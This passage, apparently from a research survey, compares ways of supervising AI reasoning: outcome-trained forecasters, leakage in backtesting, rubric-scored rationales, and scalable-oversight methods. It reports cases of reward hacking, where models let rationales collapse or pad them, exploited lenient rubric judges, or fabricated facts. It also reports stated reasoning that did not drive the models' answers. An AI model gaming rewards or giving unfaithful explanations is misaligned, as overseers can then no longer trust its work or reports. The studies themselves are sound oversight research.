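| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 0.060 |

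The improvement is large, but the untrained model started out barely better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. The sharp fall in calibration error suggests that the model improved partly by stating better probabilities, not only by reasoning better about events. A baseline that kept the old rationales and only rescaled their probabilities would have separated the two effects.

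In an earlier version of the method, described in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had a model write two rationales for each of 9,427 questions from Polymarket. They ranked each pair by how close its forecasts came to the outcome, then trained the model to prefer the closer one. They also trained a control model on randomised rankings. On 2,300 later questions, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved its Brier score from 0.212 to 0.197 with true rankings and did not improve with random ones. The gain therefore came from the outcomes, not from the news articles in the training examples.

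### What a single outcome can teach

Suppose again that an event's true chance is 60%, and that one forecaster says 60% while another says 80%. Their expected log scores are:

Forecast of 60%: 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.67

Forecast of 80%: 0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.78

The accurate forecaster scores higher on average, but the overconfident one wins by 0.29 whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. When the event does not happen, the overconfident forecaster loses by 0.69, so the size of the margins is needed to tell which forecaster is better.

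A method that records only which forecast came closer discards those margins. In this example it would choose the 80% rationale in 60% of cases and so teach overconfidence. The results from Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger fit this pattern. After training, the share of DeepSeek-R1's forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, and the share above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The forecasts had become more extreme, which on balance improved their scores. *Future-as-Label* keeps the margins, because its adjustments are proportional to differences in log score.

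Averaging over many questions removes much of the luck. The overconfident forecaster still has a 17% chance of being ahead after ten independent questions like the one above, but less than a 2% chance after a hundred. Forecasts that are closer together take many more questions to tell apart. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated 70% forecast and a poorly calibrated 60% one. If the true chance is 70% each time, the expected difference in log score is only about 0.02 per question, and it takes roughly 350 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

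Adding more questions does not help if their outcomes share a cause. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system in September 2024 forecasting American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner will do extremely well if the guess is right, and may rank first, above more careful forecasters. Even a thousand such questions would largely test that one guess. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date.

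Averaging also does not remove systematic errors in the recorded outcomes. Bosse and colleagues built an automated system that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions, and an expert who checked 100 of the resolutions found four mistakes. If a system reversed one in twenty outcomes at random, events with a true chance of 99% would appear to happen 94% of the time, and a model trained on those records would learn to predict 94%.

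Averaging also doesn't show whether a particular rationale is sound, because the reward depends only on the final number, just as STaR's depended only on the final answer. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model on a single realised outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. A long record of accurate forecasts is evidence about the forecaster, but someone facing a one-off decision still has to judge the explanation they are given.

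### Delay and leaked answers

Supervision by outcomes is practical only when the outcomes arrive soon enough to use. For some tasks the wait is short. In *GPU Forecasters* (2026), a model reasons about how fast code will run on a graphics chip, and the researchers then run the code and reward accurate predictions. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model trained on live questions as their answers came in, and over eight consecutive days it improved on a fixed set of 500 prediction questions. But *Future-as-Label* covered horizons of only days to weeks, and a normal research project is too short to check a claim about the next thirty years this way.

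Most researchers avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events as if they were still in the future. This works only if the model has no information about what happened. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that reporting the best available probability maximises the training reward, but the proof assumes the model has no such information.

The choice of question can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the fact that the question is being graded in 2025 reveals that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, allowed shortcuts of this kind. Search engines can also reveal answers, because pages change without getting a new date and today's ranking software reflects what later became important.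 A search for "wuhan" restricted to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

Telling a model to forget does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about events they had probably read about in training, and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between these questions and questions about events after the models' training. An audit found that more than 98% of the written rationales did not refer to later events, so a supervisor reading them would have seen almost nothing wrong. The models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references and had the largest remaining gaps.

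Even a faint memory can distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If h is the forecast without the leak, o the outcome and w the strength of the pull, the new forecast is (1 − w)h + wo, and its Brier score is

(1 − w)²(h − o)²

Suppose a model would give 40% to an event that in fact happened, for a score of 0.36. If leakage from a partly memorized news story moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

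To measure the effect of leakage, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about resolved questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy that read the outcomes improved its Brier score by about 0.01 with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64. Outcome training in *Future-as-Label* improved scores by 0.068 and 0.045, so the effect of heavy leakage could be mistaken for a training gain of that size.

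Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is a common way to look for leaks, but it is unreliable because models legitimately have more information about the period close to their cutoff. Four of five leading models failed the check even on questions that had all resolved after their training data ended. Zhang and Stadie instead compared models against outside references, such as forecasts that other models had made before the events. They found a sign of leakage at the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and none in five other models, though these tests could have missed leaks worth less than about 0.05.

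Turtel and colleagues sensibly used events from after the model's cutoff and wrote the questions from earlier news alone. However, they still relied on publishers' timestamps, which do not show later edits. Live questions are the most secure defence, but they bring back the delay.

### Predicting which research will work

Scientific research is another source of outcomes. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan gave models a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and asked which had scored better on a standard benchmark. They built 11,488 such pairs from public leaderboards in natural language processing, and removed results and names from the descriptions. A model got credit only if it picked the right method whichever order the two were presented in, so guessing would score 25%.

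They trained several versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One version gave only an answer, while the others wrote a rationale first and learned from a reward that depended on the answer and the format. The table compares them with GPT-5 on withheld pairs from the same field and on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction.

| Model | Same field | Other fields | Rationales |
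|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | None |
| Outcome training alone | 72.7% | 46.0% | Disappeared during training |
| Outcome training after worked examples | 71.4% | 48.4% | Coherent |
| The same, with a different training algorithm | 71.4% | 49.1% | Short and often superficial |
| GPT-5, with the most reasoning | 61.1% | 46.0% | Not examined |

The small models clearly learned something about which methods succeed in their own field. But the withheld methods came from the same years as the training methods, so the 77.1% measures how well the models judge unseen ideas, not whether they can predict later research. In other fields, where the test used papers from 2024 or later, the trained models did about as well as GPT-5.

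The rationales are more troubling. With outcome training alone, the model stopped reasoning partway through training but still earned rewards for its answers. This is reward hacking, where a model earns rewards without doing what its designers wanted. When Mule and colleagues penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before answering. They got coherent rationales by first training the model on a small set of explanations from research papers. With one of the two training algorithms, even that version drifted towards empty justifications, such as calling a method better because it was "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

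Accuracy did not fall when the rationales got worse. On 1,750 pairs assembled by another research team, the version with coherent rationales scored 61.8%, the version whose rationales had disappeared scored 65.9%, and the version with superficial rationales scored 67.5%. These are single training runs of one small model, so the ordering may not hold elsewhere. Even so, a reward for correct predictions can improve a model's judgement while its explanations deteriorate. This matters to anyone who hopes that training models on research results will prepare them for harder judgements.

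### Rationales that did not drive the forecast

Scoring a rationale by its forecast makes sense only if the rationale influenced the forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on two forecasting models developed by the company Eternis. They gave the smaller model a question with several news articles, then removed one article at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same articles. The measure of change was crude, mostly a count of shared words and characters, and with only three runs per prompt, some of the five-point shifts may have been due to chance. The true rate could therefore be lower.

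The model was much more likely to mention false evidence it had used. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model adopted the article's claims and cited it on 81% of questions. It adopted the claims without mentioning the article on only 2.5%.

Sarfati and colleagues made the larger model answer immediately, without reasoning. This answer matched the model's usual one on 67% of questions, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The outcome score therefore mainly measured the answer the model had reached before it wrote any reasoning.

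In Yuan and colleagues' work on consistency, the second model gained far more from reading forecasts with rationales than from reading the numbers alone. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but both can be true, because a rationale can report evidence that helps another reader without having produced the forecast.

One response is to check a forecast's reasons as well as its number after the event. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) did this with a fixed set of 120 resolved questions, excluding any whose answers a model might have seen in training. After each event, a model assembled a graph of the developments that had led to the outcome, and the researchers measured how many of the five most important ones a forecaster had identified in advance. Forecasters identified more of these when their forecasts were correct, which suggests that accuracy and good reasons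 tend to go together. The link is loose, however. Asking models with search tools to draw a causal graph lowered their accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%, and the graphs recovered only about 10% of the key developments under a strict matching rule.

Hindsight also introduces bias. A careful forecaster may give an event a 30% chance and list mainly the reasons against it. If the event happens, a reference built from the developments that led to it will make those reasons look irrelevant. Other researchers avoid hindsight by scoring forecasting rationales against a rubric.

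### Explanations that someone else can use

A more direct solution is to require a separate reader to make forecasts with the explanation's help. Researchers can then test the explanation's influence on the forecasts by taking it away. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a scheme of this kind, called learning the prior, in 2020.

Christiano's starting point was that a neural network trained on past cases may extend what it learned to new cases in ways that no sensible person would endorse. The scheme leaves that step to people. It searches for a text Z, containing background assumptions, causal models and estimates, that would let people predict the known cases well. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, then predict each answer y from its question x on the assumption that Z is true. The best Z maximises

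log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

This is the same as maximising the product of Z's prior plausibility and the probability of the observed answers given Z. People then use the highest-scoring text to answer new questions. They could never answer them all, so a model is trained to imitate their answers on a random sample of the new questions and then answers the rest.

For example, suppose the data are twenty elections, of which the incumbent won fourteen. One explanation is that incumbents win 70% of the time. People give it a prior plausibility of one in ten, and it gives the observed sequence of results a probability of about 5 in a million, so the product is about 5 in ten million. A rival explanation lists a special cause for every result, which gives the sequence a probability of 1. If people consider the whole list a one-in-a-billion coincidence, its product is about 500 times smaller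 than the first explanation's. If they had rated it at one in a million, it would have won. The penalty for explanations made up after the fact therefore depends on how well people judge plausibility.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes the aim as getting the answers a person would give after learning from all the data the model has seen, and calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The main difficulty is that a text capturing everything a large network has learned might be as large as the network itself, and nobody could read it or judge its plausibility as a whole. Christiano suggested letting models debate what the text implies, so that a person would need to read only the parts in dispute. *notes on learning the prior* likewise says the central issue is how to represent this background material. Searching for the best text may also be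 much harder than training a network directly.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a related test, which they call compactification, for large bodies of AI-generated research. One agent condenses the research into a few new outputs. A separate agent reads only those outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original studies. The accuracy of these predictions is the first agent's score. Human reviewers would then check a small amount of highly informative material instead of thousands of papers.

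This test can be scored immediately, unlike a forecast, because the conclusions already exist. But since it only checks a summary against those conclusions, it cannot show that they are true. If the original studies share a mistaken assumption, a summary that repeats the assumption will predict their conclusions better than one that corrects it. A summary trained to help a model predict might also come to rely on cues that mean nothing to a person. Scoring the predictions of human readers would guard against that, but it would be much more expensive. Testing the shared assumption itself would require the summary to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

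## The case for scoring the reasoning itself

Supporters of scoring the reasoning think a supervisor can judge an explanation as soon as someone writes it, without waiting for an outcome that depends partly on luck. Sound reasoning has features that a reader can recognise. A good forecaster, for example, looks up how often similar events have happened, considers evidence on the other side, and claims no more confidence than the evidence supports. A supervisor can list such features in a rubric and have people or models score explanations against it, much as teachers mark essays on questions that have no agreed answer.

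In the simplest version, a judge decides whether an explanation meets each of K criteria. If sₖ is 1 when it meets criterion k and 0 when it does not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight, then

Score = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

The formula does not use the right answer. The score is useful only if different judges give the same explanation similar marks, and if explanations with higher marks tend to support better answers. Both conditions must still hold once developers train models to score well.

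### Grading intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies have to judge their analysts' work long before they know whether it was right. After the attacks of September 11 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the US Congress required the agencies to adopt standards of analytic tradecraft. Under the resulting directive, ICD 203, analysts should, among other things, describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Officials use a detailed rating scale to grade reports against these standards. One criterion is that a report "makes accurate judgments". Graders usually cannot check this, so they instead rate how the analyst states the judgement, as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned.

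In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether graders who use this scale agree with one another. They recruited fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays, trained them for two hours, and had each score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The reports came from CREATE, a programme on collaborative reasoning run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. A single grader's marks had a reliability of 0.366, where 1 means perfect agreement, which counts as poor. Averaging three graders' marks raised the reliability to 0.608, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.897.

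Statisticians have a formula for this effect. If one grader's marks have reliability r and graders make independent errors, the average of n graders has reliability

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three graders and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the measured values. Reliability also rose when Marcoci and colleagues dropped a criterion about the use of visual information. With three graders it reached 0.759, nearly as high as doubling the number of graders would have raised it.

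Averaging graders' scores removes only the errors they do not share, so fifteen graders could reliably reward a quality unrelated to being right. Marcoci and colleagues left open whether reports that meet the standards contain better predictions. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019) summarises an argument by the psychologists David Mandel and Philip Tetlock that intelligence agencies should scientifically test their remedies for poor judgement.

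### Sixty markers of a good rationale

Tetlock later took part in a large test of this kind. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used records from a tournament that IARPA sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Participants gave probabilities for geopolitical events and often wrote down their reasons. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 forecasts with rationales.

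Before the main analysis, they defined sixty reasoning patterns, which they call explanation quality markers, and predicted whether each would accompany better or worse forecasts. One marker, statistical reasoning, is the use of past cases or data. Another, simplification bias, is a simplistic account of a complex situation. GPT-4o read each question, forecast and rationale, then scored every marker 0 (no evidence), 1 (partial or mixed evidence) or 2 (clear evidence). Scoring the whole collection cost about $400. The researchers dropped ten markers that almost never appeared and used a regression to combine the other fifty into a composite score.

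Karvetski and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the eleven forecasts before it. The composite score correlated with this measure at 0.19, compared with 0.06 for a score built from older text-analysis methods, such as counting words of various types. When they ranked forecasters by average accuracy over a season, the correlations were 0.51 for the markers and 0.39 for the older methods.

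A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, but luck makes every predictor of a single forecast's accuracy weak. In a comparison across seasons, the marker score had an average correlation of 0.16 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.13 for the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season. Past accuracy predicted a forecaster's average accuracy over a season better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.55 for the marker score. The markers are therefore most useful when the person or model has no track record.

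For single forecasts, a match between the forecast and its rationale had the largest positive weight, and extreme confidence and confirmation bias had the largest negative weights. For forecasters, a match between forecast and rationale again had the largest positive weight, followed by attention to timing and agreement with teammates. Simplification had the largest negative weight. Forecasters also did worse if their probabilities did not fit their reasons, or if they considered only the current case and ignored precedents. Of the markers with a clear statistical relationship to accuracy, 21 of 23 had the predicted direction for single forecasts, as did 34 of 36 for forecasters.

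The score was much better at finding poor rationales than at finding excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. The lowest group's Brier scores averaged 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's averaged 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A supervisor could use such a score to decide which explanations to distrust, but it is little help in choosing between two that look competent.

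The composite score also depends partly on an answer key, because Karvetski and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted accuracy on questions with known outcomes. A supervisor of ethical or philosophical arguments would have no such outcomes, and would have to borrow weights from forecasting or set them by judgement. Judgement might work to some extent, since 80% of the fifty markers went in the predicted direction, even counting those with no clear relationship to accuracy. But a score built this way would still be untested.

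### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness, guided by a checklist from their training. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the marker score, whose weights they had fitted on the three earlier seasons, on 5,190 rationales. They repeated the comparison on 42,809 rationales from a separate study, in which people rated how helpful they found each other's reasoning. The table gives the correlations with accuracy.

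| Data | Marker score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later study, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later study, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, raters seem to have been swayed by length. Their average rating correlated at 0.62 with the square root of a rationale's word count, although longer rationales were no more accurate. In a regression on length and all the markers, length had the largest weight in predicting the human ratings. Extreme confidence had the largest weight in predicting accuracy, but raters hardly penalised it. Raters also often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

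But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the human raters. They saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. The raters therefore could not check whether the forecast matched the reasoning, and that match was the most heavily weighted positive marker in the main analysis. The researchers had also fitted the marker weights to accuracy, whereas the raters were judging usefulness.

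The later study is a stronger test of the markers because its 24 questions resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ends. This rules out the leakage that could have affected the model's marks on the original tournament. Karvetski and colleagues kept the weights from the tournament, and the correlations fell only slightly. Human ratings did better than the markers on single forecasts this time, even though the raters again favoured longer rationales. So the finding that models judge forecasting rationales better than people do is reliable only for averages over many rationales by the same forecaster.

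The marker scores also depend on how the supervisor asks for them. When the researchers had GPT-4o score each marker separately instead of all sixty at once, only 60% of the scores stayed the same. The researchers suggest that seeing related markers together helps a model tell them apart.

### Training a forecaster on its reasoning

If a rubric can pick out bad reasoning, a developer can use it as a reward. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a rubric this way to train DeepForecaster, a 35-billion-parameter model that searches the web before giving a probability.

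The first step was to change how the model searches. An ordinary search agent keeps everything it reads in one growing text, which fills up with old and repeated material. DeepForecaster instead keeps a notebook, where it records its current probabilities, its reasons, the evidence and what to look up next each time it finishes a line of inquiry. The software then discards the raw search results, and the model continues from the question and the notebook. This divides the work into segments that a judge can score separately.

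A second model, GLM-5.2, scores each segment on a rubric with five parts.

| Part | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Search | Queries aimed at information that could change the forecast, and stopping when more searching adds little |
| Evidence | Reliable, current and relevant sources, with rumours and repeated reports treated as such |
| Inference | Facts kept apart from assumptions, and serious attention to competing scenarios |
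| Probability | A number with a defensible basis, and changes in proportion to new evidence |
| History | A notebook that preserves evidence, conflicts and uncertainty without distortion |

Each part has three criteria, and the judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. If x is the total over all fifteen criteria, the rubric score is U = x/30. The reward r for the segment is

r = U if the judge finds no serious violation

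r = −1 if it finds one

Serious violations include fabricating facts or using untraceable ones, distorting the notebook, drifting to a different event or date, and using a leaked outcome. A segment with 21 points earns 0.70, but it scores −1 instead if the judge catches one invented statistic.

The penalty works only if the judge catches enough fabrications. Suppose inventing a fact would raise the rubric score from U to U′, and the judge catches inventions with probability q. The expected reward for inventing is (1 − q)U′ − q, so it pays only if

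q < (U′ − U) / (1 + U′)

If an undetected fabrication would raise the score from 0.70 to 0.90, an honest explanation scores higher on average as long as the judge catches at least 11% of such fabrications. If a caught fabrication scored 0 instead, the judge would have to catch more than 22%.

Chai and colleagues used no outcomes in training. The questions had not resolved when the judge scored the segments, and the researchers instructed the judge not to guess the answer or make its own forecast. An earlier round of fine-tuning taught the model to use the notebook by imitating worked examples. The researchers screened these examples for fabrications and mismatched evidence, but not for whether the forecasts came true. The five parts of the rubric have equal weight, so they did not need outcomes to fit the weights either.

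They justify the method with a theorem. Let Vₖ be the final reward that one should expect given everything up to the end of segment k. An ideal rubric would score each segment by how much it changed that expectation:

rₖ = Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁

On average, training on these scores would push the model in the same direction as training on outcomes, but with less noise, because the scores exclude any luck that comes after the segment. An overconfident forecaster would no longer earn a higher reward when the event happened to go its way. But the theorem describes a perfect rubric, and only experiments can show whether fifteen criteria marked by GLM-5.2 come close to one.

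### How much the rubric added

Chai and colleagues tested the model on 126 questions from Polymarket that resolved in early September 2026 and on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. They trained two versions with reinforcement learning, one using GRPO, which compares the rewards for several attempts at the same question, and one using PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

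| Model | Brier score, Polymarket | Brier score, ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary search | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With the notebook, no training | 0.193 | Not tested |
| With the notebook and fine-tuning | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| The same, after rubric training with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| The same, after rubric training with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Market price at the deadline | 0.134 | Not applicable |

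On Polymarket questions, the PPO version improved on the original model by 0.074, of which fine-tuning contributed 0.031, the notebook 0.028 and the rubric 0.015. On ForecastBench, the rubric contributed 0.041, and the notebook and fine-tuning together contributed 0.006. Both versions beat GPT-5.5 with ordinary search, which scored 0.205 and 0.184.

The smaller gain could easily be luck. If two versions of a model typically differ by 0.15 in their Brier scores on a question, the standard error of the average difference over 126 questions is about 0.013. Rubric training also had mixed effects when the researchers applied it to the original model, using ordinary search and one reward for the whole attempt. GRPO improved the Polymarket score from 0.221 to 0.162, as much as the notebook and fine-tuning did together, but PPO worsened it to about 0.238. These results are encouraging evidence that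 training without outcomes can improve forecasts, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Another complication is that the rubric allows the model to use betting odds as evidence and to base a probability on a market price. In one case, the model had to forecast whether a television episode would include the word "leprechaun". It started at 4%, learned that a central character was half-leprechaun, found a high price on Polymarket, and ended at 95%, which was sensible and correct. But some of the improvement may have come from learning to trust other forecasters who were already more accurate. A model working on an open research problem would have no such price to consult. Repeating the test with market prices hidden would show how much of the gain remains.

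### Errors that did not change the outcome

To show why outcomes make a poor reward, Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions. They checked each attempt by hand for process errors, such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. The models predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with errors as in attempts without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes cannot reveal errors in the process.

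The same finding raises a doubt about rubrics. If flawed reasoning reaches the right outcome as often as sound reasoning does, removing the flaws may not make forecasts any better. A rubric could be measuring how well an explanation follows the conventions of good argument, while something else determines accuracy.

The first reason not to go that far is that the sample was small. Even if the 150 attempts had divided evenly into those with and without errors, and about 70% had been right, accuracy in the two groups would have had to differ by about 15 percentage points to rule out chance. Several attempts shared each question, which weakens the comparison further. Karvetski and colleagues needed tens of thousands of rationales to measure their correlation of 0.19 precisely, and an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed here.

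Counting correct predictions also misses much of the harm that bad reasoning does. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a forecaster who overstates the evidence says 90%. That forecaster picks the right side as often as one who says 70%, but has an expected Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.21. The results for DeepForecaster fit this explanation. After rubric training with PPO, the model's Brier score on Polymarket questions improved, while its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.0%, a difference of one question. If the training improved anything, it was how well the model's confidence matched the evidence.

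The link between process and outcome also depends on which part of the process a researcher measures. Chi and colleagues measured what share of a forecasting model's sources reappeared in the evidence they gathered after the event. When models searched and drew a causal graph, the share was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones. When models searched without the graph, the shares were nearly equal, at 63.7% and 61.5%. Even a rubric criterion that sounds reasonable needs its own evidence that it goes with better answers.

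### When a rubric becomes a style to imitate

The forecasters in IARPA's tournament did not know that a model would later score their rationales for sixty markers, but a model in training learns what earns points. It could learn to include a base rate, a counterargument and a note of uncertainty in every answer without letting any of them affect its conclusion. Training may also make the score less informative even if the model doesn't game it. The composite score distinguishes poor rationales from adequate ones, and a model trained to score well soon stops writing poor ones. Its explanations then fall in the range where a higher score meant little among human forecasters.

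*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how models exploit rubrics. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the rewards, and in others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judge's marks. For criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit, the researchers measured the share of that credit, by weight, that all three checkers rejected.

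With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The reward kept climbing while the checkers' scores levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for claims the answer only implied, and for on-topic material that did not make the required point.

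A better judge therefore helps, but the rubric can also be the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

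The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent this, and their final judges were also models, which could miss the same errors. Still, the pattern resembles the human raters' preference for long rationales.

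DeepForecaster's rubric avoids some of these problems. Many of its criteria describe what a forecaster should not do, it penalizes fabrication heavily, and its instructions forbid the judge to reward length. The model's responses still grew 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, though this may reflect more careful reasoning, since the forecasts did not get worse. Training was also short, with 680 questions in 136 batches of five, so it gives little indication of what would happen if a developer kept training the model to raise its score. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, scores on an independent medical test peaked after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of the gain.

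Researchers have proposed several defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak rubrics before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. When training stops narrowing the gap, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric was meant to teach. In their runs, the measure's correlation with the leading models' marks was 0.91 to 0.97.

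Most of this research detects gaming by comparing the training judge with a stronger one, but a developer supervising the most capable model available may not have a stronger judge. In forecasting, the developer can instead train on the rubric today and compare the scores with events a few months later. For a philosophical argument, the developer would have to rely on experts, who may not agree about which arguments are good.

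## The case for using disagreement among experts

When experts disagree, developers usually choose the training label by vote. On a question that no expert can answer, voting may discard the most useful things the experts know. A specialist who cannot pick the right option may still be certain that one option is wrong, and someone in the minority may understand why most people get the question wrong. The methods below try to recover that knowledge from the pattern of answers.

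### Experts who can only rule options out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy without anyone knowing the right answers. The method relies on specialists to rule out answers that fall within their own narrow fields. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but can often say that the illness is not cardiovascular.

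Their method needs multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one option. Because the researcher picks the specialist at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A model that answers correctly never chooses the ruled-out option, while a model that answers wrongly chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1). If A is the model's accuracy and r is the rate at which it chooses ruled-out options, then r = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives

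A = 1 − (K − 1)r

With four options, a model that chooses a ruled-out option 10% of the time has an accuracy of 70%.

A label that rules out an option conveys less than one that names the right answer, so the researcher needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many of them to get the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four times as many for a model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, and 71 times as many for a model with 20% accuracy on sixteen-option questions.

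The table compares the estimates with accuracy measured on all the known answers. The ± figures are the typical standard deviation of one run.

| Test | All known answers | Ruled-out labels only | Ruled-out and ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
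| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 44.9% ± 2.4 |

The method works as the algebra predicts, but these tests check little more than the algebra, because Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out labels from the known answers instead of asking human specialists to rule labels out. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with sixteen possible industries, the estimate from ruled-out labels was 10.8% ± 16.5, too imprecise to be useful.

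Yin and colleagues also used the labels as a training signal. They used two programs that search for good ways to chain model calls together, and scored each design by how well it avoided ruled-out options. The resulting systems beat several hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts. The researchers ran each search with both the raw avoidance rate and the corrected accuracy, then reported whichever did better. Because the two measures rank designs identically, the difference between their results may be partly luck, and reporting only the better result biases the comparison in the method's favor.

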